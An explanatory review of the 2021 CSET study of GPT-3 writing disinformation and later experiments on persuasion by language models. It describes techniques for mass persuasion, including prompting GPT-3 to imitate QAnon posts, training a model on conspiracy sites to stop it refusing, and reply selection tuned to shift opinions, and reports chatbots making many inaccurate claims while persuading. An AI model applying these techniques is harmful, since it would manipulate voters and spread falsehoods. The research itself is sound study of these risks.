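# The 2021 Georgetown experiment on political persuasion by GPT-3, and the research that followed

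## How the 2021 experiment worked and what it found

*Truth, Lies, and Automation* is a 2021 report on whether a language model, a computer program that generates text, could write the material for a disinformation campaign. Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organization at Georgetown University. They tested GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had unveiled the year before, on six tasks. In one, which they called narrative persuasion, Americans read short political messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, and answered survey questions about withdrawing US troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China. Journalists most often quoted the finding that the share of respondents opposed to sanctions doubled.

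CSET, founded in January 2019, studies the effects of emerging technologies on security, according to *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021), another of its reports. The experiment concerned influence operations, which are covert or deceptive efforts to sway the opinions of a target audience. The best-known case was Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election, which took the work of hundreds of people, many of them at a company called the Internet Research Agency (IRA). The CSET team wanted to know how much of that work a machine could take over. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes their conclusion that "no currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA."

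### GPT-3 and the human-machine team

GPT-3 is a neural network, a statistical model with adjustable values called parameters. It has 175 billion of them. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers train such a model by trial and error on an enormous body of text. The model predicts the next word of a document, and training adjusts the parameters to make later predictions more accurate. The trained model can continue a text it has never seen. Given "The meaning of life is", GPT-3 continued with "contained in every single expression of life."

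People steered GPT-3 with a prompt, the beginning of a document for it to continue. *Disinformation at Scale*, the slides for Lohn and Musser's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2021, includes an example based on QAnon, a conspiracy theory whose followers decode cryptic posts by a supposed government insider. The prompt was an instruction to write such messages, followed by numbered samples. GPT-3 continued with "Example 4", a new set of cryptic questions in the same style.

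GPT-3 drifted off topic in longer texts and made up facts. Lohn explained in an interview on CSET's website that it had a poor grasp of Covid because its training text predated the pandemic. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers, so users could submit a prompt and receive the continuation but could not download the model. According to Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale*, only researchers whom the company had vetted had access in 2021. Threatpost reported that Lohn told his Black Hat audience the CSET team had worked with GPT-3 for six months.

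Because GPT-3's output varied from one attempt to the next, and some of it was bad, the team studied GPT-3 working with a person, which they called a human-machine team. The person writes the prompt, reads the output, changes the prompt if necessary, and picks or edits the best results. An editor could quickly catch errors such as a reference to "Mayor Trump" in one draft news story about a protest in Washington. Musser told an audience at a CSET event that the best results came from "rapidly iterating feedback loops between a human and a model." Choosing good outputs before anyone else sees them is called curation, and it matters a great deal when interpreting the persuasion result.

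The six tasks covered most of the writing that a disinformation campaign needs. For narrative reiteration, GPT-3 had to write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial. For narrative elaboration, it had to develop a medium-length story from a headline, and for narrative manipulation, it had to rewrite a news article with a chosen slant. Narrative seeding meant inventing new conspiracy material, and narrative wedging meant writing messages for particular racial or religious groups, to divide people or prompt them to act. Narrative persuasion meant changing people's views, in some cases with messages tailored to their politics.

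On most of these tasks, the researchers judged whether the text stayed on theme, matched the style and would seem real to a reader. They could show that GPT-3 imitated QAnon posts, for instance, but they had no ethical way to find out whether QAnon followers would respond to the imitations. The persuasion test, by contrast, measured the opinions of people who read the messages.

### The persuasion test

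The researchers chose two policy questions: should the United States remove its remaining troops from Afghanistan, and should it impose sanctions on China? Unlike abortion or gun control, neither was an issue on which most Americans already had a side. SC Media, which interviewed Lohn and Musser before their Black Hat talk, described them as topics that do not usually provoke strong partisan feelings.

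GPT-3 then wrote arguments for and against each policy, and the slides give an example of each. The message for withdrawal begins "The United States is spending precious capital on a fruitless war" and mentions the national debt and the children of Afghanistan. The message against withdrawal concedes that challenges will remain whatever happens and argues for keeping a presence in the country for the sake of stability. On China, the message for sanctions accuses President Obama of weakness over Chinese hacking and adds, "We can't allow President Trump to make the same mistake." The message against calls sanctions "senseless self-harm" that would make it harder to cooperate with China on climate change.

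These are ordinary political arguments, like those anyone might post under a news story. They are roughly one or two sentences long and mostly opinion, with few claims that a fact-checker could rule true or false. So although the report is about disinformation, its persuasion test measured whether people would become more supportive of a policy after reading arguments for it, not whether they would come to believe something untrue.

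The China examples also suggest how the messages were tailored, or fitted to what the writer knows about the reader. An attack on Obama combined with an appeal to Trump seems designed for Republicans, and a concern about climate cooperation seems designed for Democrats. The slides do not label the messages by party, but according to CSET's summary, the team tailored some of them to the target's political ideology or affiliation.

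GPT-3 wrote candidate messages, and people selected which ones to use. In the sanctions test, respondents saw five short messages "written by GPT-3 and selected by humans," according to the summary.

The study used a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to see different material and then compare their answers. A control group sees no persuasive message, or only a neutral one, to show what people would have said anyway. If 30% of the control group opposes a policy, and 45% of the people who read arguments against it do, the arguments probably account for the difference, because chance alone decided who read them. The size of that difference is the effect size.

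According to Dunhill's *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* (2021), respondents rated how convincing the statements were and gave their own position on the policy. These questions measure different things, since a person can find an argument quite convincing without changing their position, or dislike an argument and still be moved by it a little.

### How large the effect was

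According to CSET's summary, the messages led respondents to change their positions on both issues. The only number given is for China, where the percentage opposed to sanctions doubled among people who saw the five messages. This is one of four possible results, since there were two issues and two directions on each, and authors do not usually put their weakest finding in a summary. The summary gives no figure for the change in opinion on Afghanistan.

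Other accounts give different figures. Breaking Defense, reporting on a CSET event, wrote that people who had read arguments against sanctions were 50% more likely than the control group to oppose them. Dunhill reports that respondents were 54% more likely to agree with a position after reading statements in its favor. He does not name the issue, but he attributes the figure to "another political scenario" after discussing China, which suggests Afghanistan. The 54% might also be the Breaking Defense figure before rounding.

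A doubling and a 50% increase cannot both describe the same comparison. If 20% of the control group opposed sanctions (an invented number), a doubling would raise the share to 40%, while a 50% increase would raise it to 30%. The summary is more likely to be right, because the researchers wrote it themselves, while the other two figures come from reporters. Dunhill's article also wrongly describes GPT-3 as open-source and freely available. Neither the summary nor the press accounts give the two percentages behind the word "doubled", so readers cannot tell how many people changed their minds.

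"Doubled" describes a relative change, and the same relative change can represent very different numbers of people. Suppose opposition to a policy rises from 10% to 20%. It has doubled, and 10 more people in every 100 now oppose the policy. If opposition rises from 30% to 60%, it has also doubled, but 30 more people in every 100 oppose the policy, and opponents have become the majority. These differences, 10 and 30, are measured in percentage points, which are usually a better guide to political importance. Relative figures look most dramatic when the starting share is small, and opposition to sanctions on China may well have started small.

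It would also help to know where the new opponents came from, since surveys often let people say that they have no opinion. The share opposed can double because supporters changed sides, or because people who had never considered the matter picked the side they had just read about, which is much easier to bring about.

The accounts also disagree about the number of respondents. Dunhill gives 1,171, while Infosecurity Magazine (2021), covering the Black Hat talk two months later, gives around 1,700. The researchers may have counted different groups on the two occasions, such as everyone they recruited and everyone whose answers they used, but neither article explains its figure. This matters less than the conflict over the effect. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the larger figure would make them only about a sixth narrower.

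A rough calculation shows what effects a sample of this size could detect. It uses an invented split of the 1,171 people into five equal groups of about 234, with one control group and one group for each side of each issue. A rise from 20% opposed in one group to 40% in another would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 points, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A rise from 20% to 30% would be only just distinguishable from chance, and a rise from 10% to 15%, also a 50% increase, would not be. So if "doubled" is right, the effect was probably real, though its size is quite uncertain.

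The ratings of the messages are less disputed, at least partly because only Dunhill reports them. Respondents found the statements at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, regardless of their politics, and 70% of the time when a statement matched their own viewpoint.

The gap of 7 points may reflect people's tendency to be generous to arguments for things they already believe, rather than a benefit of tailoring. Dunhill's wording, that the statements "held the same viewpoint as the participants", fits either explanation. Isolating the effect of tailoring would require showing some members of a party the message written for their party and other members a general message on the same side of the issue, then comparing their opinions. Neither the summary nor the press coverage reports such a comparison. Later experiments with better designs examined whether tailoring works in general.

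### What the design could not show

The experiment's biggest gap is that it did not compare GPT-3's arguments with human-written ones. People who read five arguments against sanctions answered differently from people who read none, which shows that reading the arguments had an effect, but not that GPT-3 was good at writing them. Five messages that a person wrote with little effort might have done the same. SC Media reported Lohn and Musser's caution that they could not yet say whether GPT-3 was as convincing as a human writer, or whether people would be similarly swayed by "literally any tweet mentioning any argument." A later GPT-3 experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, included human-written propaganda to allow this comparison.

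The choice of issues probably made persuasion easier. Someone who has hardly thought about sanctions has few counterarguments, and five messages arguing for the same side may be most of what they have ever read on the subject. The result is weak evidence of how the same messages would work on a question where people have firm views and hear from both sides every day.

Respondents gave their opinions right after reading, when the arguments were fresh, and some may have guessed what answer the researchers were looking for. Musser told the CSET event that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the findings, including how long the effects would last. A change of opinion that lasted only until the end of the questionnaire would be of little use to anyone running an influence operation. The interviewer who spoke to Lohn for the CSET website described the result more modestly than most reporters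 did, crediting GPT-3 with "at least a limited amount" of persuasion.

The survey tested only messages that a human editor had selected, so its results reflect GPT-3 and an editor working together. Unselected output might have done worse. Anyone running a real operation could hire an editor too, but the editor's workload would depend on how many messages had to be discarded for each one kept. If the researchers kept every second message, one editor could supply a large campaign, whereas at a rate of one in fifty GPT-3 saved much less work than it seemed to.

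### The dispute over press coverage

An argument centered on curation broke out within days of the report's release. Some of the coverage was sensational, with headlines that GPT-3 could now dupe human readers. Axios wrote on May 19, 2021, the day the report came out, that the technology's results in the hands of experienced operators were "nothing less than frightening."

The Next Web replied on May 25 with *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated* (2021), which concluded, "The research is strong, but the coverage highly exaggerates." The article argued that GPT-3 was as likely to produce gibberish as sense, and that even tweet-length text needed heavy curation before it was usable. It said a troll farm had no reason to go to this trouble, because its staff already knew which talking points worked and a simple program could collect more from any radical political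 forum.

The article was right that GPT-3 had not duped anyone by itself, and that a person can write a two-sentence argument without help. But it overcorrected. It said the experiment showed that people agreed more with misinformation, although the sample messages are mostly opinion. It also dismissed GPT-3's longer articles as "pretty much useless" for deception, although CSET had rated the model as good at developing stories from headlines and reasonably good at rewriting news. CSET also found that GPT-3 excelled at writing short messages on a set theme with little human involvement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it produces gibberish half the time.

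Musser's remarks at Black Hat that August amount to an answer to The Next Web, though he did not direct them at it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he said that a mass of GPT-3's arguments for a position might have something like the effect in the survey "even if those arguments aren't particularly good." Buchanan had similarly told Axios that GPT-3's real power lay in scale, because it let operators try out many variants of a message.

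The experiment's main weakness is that almost any argument might shift people on an issue they have barely considered. If so, the survey is poor evidence that GPT-3 writes well, but the quality of the writing also matters less than how cheaply someone can produce a great deal of it. The survey did not test the effect of mass production either, because its respondents read five selected messages. Unselected messages might not have worked, and fifty might have moved people no further than five.

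The CSET researchers also called their results "a low-end estimate of what systems like GPT-3 can offer," because adversaries with more money, more technical skill and no ethical limits could get more out of such a model than four people with borrowed access. That was reasonable as a claim about what the technology could do, but it does not apply to the doubling in the survey. The survey showed people the messages and asked for their opinion a moment later, so the same messages could easily have had a smaller effect in a crowded social media feed.

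## Later experiments with written messages

Later researchers kept the format of CSET's survey, in which people read a fixed text once and then gave their opinion, but added human-written texts, which CSET had not included. They also recruited more people and preregistered most of their experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Preregistration makes it harder to lead with the best of several results, which is a concern with the single figure in CSET's summary.

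### GPT-3 against human writers

The closest successor was *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, by Josh Goldstein, a researcher at CSET, and four colleagues at Stanford University. They surveyed 8,221 US adults in December 2021. They started with six articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with the Iranian or Russian state. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences stating the article's main point and three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects to show the style. GPT-3 wrote three new articles per topic, 18 in all, and the researchers rejected an output only if it was too short or too long.

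They then summarized each original article in a one-sentence claim. One was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall, and another was that the United States had faked reports of a chemical attack in Syria to justify bombing an air base. Each respondent rated four claims without reading about them, as a control, and rated the other two after reading an article on each. Without an article, 24.4% of respondents agreed with the claim, compared with 43.5% after reading GPT-3's articles and 47.4% after reading the original propaganda.

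Most of the gap between GPT-3 and the propagandists came from two of GPT-3's 18 articles, which didn't make the intended claim. Without them, agreement rose to 45.6%, and the remaining difference from the original propaganda could be due to chance. Better prompts helped about as much. The original articles contained typos and grammatical errors, so the researchers corrected the examples and gave GPT-3 their own clean statement of the claim. Agreement then reached 46.4%.

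With edited prompts and the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the real propaganda. This figure probably overstates the benefit of curation. The researchers used the survey results to identify the best articles, so the choice partly reflected chance, and a propagandist choosing by eye would not have those results. The edited prompts also contained the sentence that respondents would later rate, an advantage the original propagandists did not have. The researchers raised a similar concern, and checked whether readers found the articles trustworthy and well written. GPT-3 did at least as well as the propagandists on both measures, although only 38.7% of readers trusted the original propaganda.

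Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested messages about policies rather than factual claims. (An LLM, or large language model, is a program like GPT-3.) They ran three experiments in November and December 2022 with 4,829 Americans. One was about banning smoking in public places, and another was about banning assault weapons. In the last, each person read about a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave or automatic voter registration. A 2022 version of GPT-3 wrote the smoking messages, and its successor GPT-3.5 wrote the rest.

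Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100, read a message of roughly 200 to 300 words, and then rated their support again. The control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing. Asking everyone twice makes small changes easier to detect because researchers can account for each person's initial rating.

Compared with the control group, readers of the AI messages became 3.6 points more supportive of the smoking ban, 1.8 points more supportive of the weapons ban, and 3.2 points more supportive of the policies in the last experiment. Messages by ordinary people competing for a $100 prize raised support by 3.4 points for the smoking ban and 2.4 points for the weapons ban. The differences between the AI and human messages could easily be due to chance. The human writers were not professionals, though, and a political consultant might have done better.

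Bai and colleagues also tested curation, much as CSET had. They asked 300 people per topic to read five AI messages each and choose the most persuasive. The chosen messages moved readers by 5.0 points on smoking and 2.4 on weapons. Across both topics, selection added about 0.9 points, though the margin of error around that estimate just reached zero. Human selection may therefore help a little, but the unselected messages also persuaded readers. This eases the concern that CSET's result depended on human selection, at least for the slightly newer models that Bai and colleagues used.

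### Why the effects range from 2 points to 20

GPT-3's propaganda raised agreement by 19 points, while the policy messages moved people by 2 to 4. The subject matter probably explains much of the difference. Few Americans would already have had a view on whether Saudi Arabia had promised money for the wall, so someone who reads an article reporting that it did learns a new "fact" and has little reason to doubt it. Most Americans have heard the arguments about assault weapons for years, and a 285-word message is unlikely to contain anything new to them.

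The two teams also measured opinion change differently. The main figure in the propaganda experiment is the share of people who agreed, while Bai and colleagues reported the average change on a 100-point scale. Suppose 20 in every 100 people move from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree". The share who agree rises by 20 points. But if the five possible answers count as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, each of those people has moved by 25 points, so the average rises by only 5. The same change of opinion can therefore look four times as large in the first measure as in the second. The doubling CSET reported was also in a share of people.

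The result also depends on the comparison. GPT-3's propaganda scored 19 points above no article and 4 points below the original propaganda. Only the 4-point difference measures GPT-3's skill as a writer, because the 19-point difference mostly reflects the effect that any competent article on the subject would have.

### Whether larger models persuade better

GPT-3 was an old model by the time these two papers appeared. If persuasiveness grows with model size, their results would understate what newer models can do. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested whether larger models are more persuasive, using 24 models. Anyone could download 22 of them, which ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus, then leading commercial models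 from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Companies train their models in different ways, which could hide the effect of size. So the researchers trained the raw versions of the 22 downloadable models to follow instructions, using the same 10,000 examples for each. Every model then wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten issues, such as border restrictions and assisted suicide. In April and May 2024, the researchers asked 25,982 US adults for their opinion on one issue each, after showing them either a single message or nothing.

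A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. In the main analysis, each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points. This overestimates the gains among the largest models, where a curve that levels off fits the data better. According to that curve, a model ten times the assumed size of the commercial ones would gain less than 1 point. Qwen1.5-7B, which has a twenty-fifth as many parameters as GPT-3, did about as well as Claude-3-Opus. No model significantly outperformed the human-written messages, which an earlier study had found to be persuasive.

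Larger models may have been more persuasive simply because their messages were more often legible, on topic and on the correct side of the issue. The researchers scored each message on these criteria, which the smallest models often failed to meet. Once the analysis accounted for these scores, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The commercial models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve further on these criteria. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their experiment was not designed to establish this cause, and that under a different curve, which fits somewhat less well, future models could gain up to 5 points.

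In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a model to persuade, which the studies above had not done. The model had only 8 billion parameters. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it from refusing persuasive tasks, and then on a collection of persuasive arguments. In an experiment with 835 Americans, the second stage increased the change in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, so it allows comparisons between different scales.) A further stage, in which the model learned from pairs of stronger and weaker arguments, added almost nothing.

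In the same experiment, GPT-4's texts persuaded people no more than neutral texts did. This result differs from those of the larger studies, and the researchers had not preregistered the experiment, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 cannot persuade. The gain from training is more believable, and it suggests that someone who wanted more persuasive text would do better to train a small model to persuade than to wait for a larger one.

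### Whether tailoring helps

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, compared tailored messages with generic ones, a comparison missing from the accounts of CSET's test. They recruited 8,587 Americans and covered four issues, including sanctions on China, which CSET had also used.

Participants first gave ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on the spot for everyone except a control group, which read nothing. Some people received a generic message, written without any personal information. Others received a message based on one to nine of their own characteristics. A third group received messages tailored to characteristics they did not have, to test whether any benefit came from a good match. The table gives the effect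 of each kind of message, in percentage points relative to the control group.

| Issue | Generic | Tailored correctly | Tailored wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All four combined | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Overall, tailored messages did no better than generic ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader did not help either. One possible reason is that its messages relied on crude stereotypes of what, say, a religious Democrat in her fifties believes. Another is that the best argument for a policy is much the same for everyone.

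Readers noticed the tailoring to some extent. Those with correctly tailored messages were 4 points more likely than readers of generic ones to say that the message would persuade someone somewhat like themselves, but the tailored messages did not change opinions any more than the generic ones did. This is a further reason not to treat the ratings in CSET's survey as evidence that tailoring works.

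In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found a similar result on more divisive issues. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration and another on teachers' political views in the classroom, with about 1,800 Americans in each. GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial position, and people with neutral views were assigned a side. Generic and tailored messages both moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear difference between them. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points, so any benefit of tailoring was probably smaller than that.

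Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence on the other side in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person online for about ten minutes, each arguing an assigned side. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and party. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have it.

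The researchers reported that, leaving aside ties, GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. The 81.2% figure they also reported is an increase in odds, not a percentage of people. Raising even odds, 1 to 1, by 81.2% gives 1.81 to 1, or a probability of 64.4%.

More importantly, the 81.2% combines the effects of replacing a human opponent with GPT-4 and of giving it personal information. Measuring the effect of tailoring alone requires comparing GPT-4 with and without that information. The original paper reported that this difference was statistically significant, but the researchers had made a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) put the gain from tailoring at 48.7%, with a margin of error from a 2.9% loss to a 127.6% gain. The researchers now say that this comparison cannot establish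 an advantage for tailoring.

So the studies conflict less than they appear to. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates for each combination of opponent and information, too few to estimate the effect precisely. Hackenburg and Margetts showed correctly tailored messages to about 5,500 people, so their result is much more informative about written messages. Personal information may still be more useful in a debate, where GPT-4 can respond to what the other person says.

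Other kinds of tailoring may also work better. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues reported that ChatGPT's messages were more effective when matched to psychological traits such as personality and moral values. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found the same for political ads matched to personality. Hackenburg and Margetts tested only tailoring to demographic and political facts. Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into their result, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that it did not show tailoring to be ineffective in general.

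In the 2026 experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, tailored GPT-4 texts had no more effect than neutral ones. The experiment included no untailored version of the GPT-4 texts, so it cannot show whether tailoring made a difference. For a single political message tailored using the kind of data found in a voter file, the best evidence is that tailoring adds little or nothing.

### AI and human persuaders overall

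In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined the results of experiments that compared AI with human persuaders directly. They found seven usable studies with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons, including the GPT-3 propaganda experiment, two of the experiments by Bai and colleagues, and the debates. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 (an invented but plausible figure), AI's advantage would be half a point, with a margin of error from about 1 point behind to 2 points ahead.

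The results behind this average vary widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. This is not surprising, since the human writers ranged from foreign propagandists to members of the public writing for a prize, and the outcomes ranged from policy support to ratings of how effective a vaccination message seemed. The researchers found that none of the model, the topic or the format explained the variation by itself. The three together explained most of it, but the researchers acknowledge that a calculation with that many factors and only 12 results can fit almost any data.

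The estimate also depends on which studies are included. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had an AI system carry out a meta-analysis on nearly the same question. The analysis found an advantage for AI of 0.14 standard deviations, which chance would not easily explain, and even more disagreement between studies. Five of its eight studies were also in the earlier analysis, and one of the other three did not measure persuasion. The researchers call the two estimates similar because they differ by less than 0.20, but that is a loose standard when both effects are smaller than 0.20.

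Hölbling and colleagues stopped their search for studies in May 2025 and pooled seven comparisons that used fixed texts with five that used conversations. The AI and human written messages in this section were roughly equal in persuasiveness, but conversation may be different. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary human persuaders did.

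## Experiments in which people converse with an AI

A chatbot might be more persuasive than a fixed text because it can respond to the objections a person actually raises, which a writer has to guess, or because it can keep supplying facts for as long as the person keeps talking. Recent experiments have partly separated the effects of these two abilities.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

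The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), some of whom had also run the test of 24 models on written messages. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they recruited 76,977 UK adults for an experiment covering 19 models and 707 political positions. They instructed each model to argue for a given position. Participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

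Some participants read a 200-word message instead. In the version that *Science* published in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that a message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points further. With the newer GPT-4.5, a message moved readers by 6.9 points and a conversation added another 3.6. Argyle and colleagues had earlier found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message. But their experiments were much smaller, and their interactive version encouraged people to think through the issue themselves, which may work less well than arguing with them.

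Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than how developers had trained them. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used in a model's initial training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training (the training a developer does after the initial stage) were 3.5 points apart. That is more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

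The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and the trained copy picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of Llama, a family of models that anyone can download. A Llama model with only 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points. An editor's time might have limited a human-machine team in 2021, but it need not limit a campaign now that a model can choose the replies. Someone would first have to collect thousands of conversations with measured opinions to train that model.

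The researchers also compared eight prompts. The most effective one told the model to provide facts and evidence, and it moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The plain instruction did better than prompts based on appeals to the person's moral values or on deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens without judgment and asks about personal experience. Tailoring messages to each person added only 0.4 points.

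These results suggest that giving facts persuades people more than tailoring replies to them does. Across the experiment's many conditions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. But the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, and a prompt that asks for facts may change other things about a conversation.

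The most persuasive settings often produced inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web access check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The checking model rated 81% of the claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62% accurate when the prompt asked for facts and 78% when it did not. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, training and tailoring would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

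The errors may be a side effect of producing so many claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### AI against expert human persuaders

If facts explain AI's persuasiveness, a person who types slowly should be at a disadvantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, AI moved opinions on British policy issues by about 13 points, while members of the public moved them by 4.7.

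The researchers then looked for stronger opponents. They held a tournament among 1,154 people and invited back roughly the top tenth, whom AI beat by 5.6 points. AI also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and the researchers had paid them to prepare for about eight hours. It beat 19 professional canvassers, most of whom had held thousands of such conversations, by 5.9 points. The best performers in these groups could win up to £1,000.

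Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They practiced against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about a minute and a half to write them. The AI's replies had averaged 294 words and taken less than a second. So the researchers made a version of the AI wait about 92 seconds and write replies of about the same length as the debaters'. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of zero and a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. The number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

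This is better evidence for the role of facts than the comparison of prompts, because the constrained AI could still respond to whatever the person had said. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, while their ratings of its warmth fell by only about half as much. The researchers restricted facts, length and speed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also tested only typed conversation between strangers. A doorstep canvasser can talk much faster than anyone can type, and the researchers had turned off copying and pasting, which a human campaigner could use to send prepared answers.

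In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, they increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. Unlike CSET's experiment, which measured only stated opinions, this one measured how much money people gave up, although the sum was small and the researchers had just given it to them.

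### Candidates, campaign ads and newer models

People are harder to persuade about a choice they have already made. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in three national elections. The US experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Participants said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, then talked to a chatbot that supported one of them. The later experiments covered the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

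In the US, support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary that *Nature* published with the study. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris in about six minutes. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs produced shifts of 10 points or more. This fits the suspicion that CSET's choice of issues made persuasion easier, since far fewer voters would have had a settled view on psychedelics than on Trump.

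Voters in the American presidential race may also have been unusually hard to persuade. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, by Waldron (2026), covers this study and the *Levers* experiments, and reports shifts of 10 points or more among opposition voters "in many cases". In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents, although the researchers had instructed the models to stick to facts. Discussing policy was more persuasive than discussing the candidates' personalities.

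Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than 1 percentage point, but their estimate comes from other studies that used different methods. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots and an ad directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, some of their participants watched a 30-to-60-second video arguing that immigrants in the US illegally should qualify for in-state college tuition. The video raised the share who agreed by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbot conversations raised it by an average of 20.3 points across four AI models. Like the doubling that CSET reported, these figures measure changes in the share of people who held a view, not average shifts on a scale. The conversations also took much longer than the video, which may account for part of the chatbots' larger effect.

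In November 2025 the researchers compared newer models on the same tuition question and on a $15 minimum wage, in two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. This time each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows how many percentage points each chatbot shifted the share of people supporting the policy in the direction it argued for, relative to the control group.

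| Model | Both prompts | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

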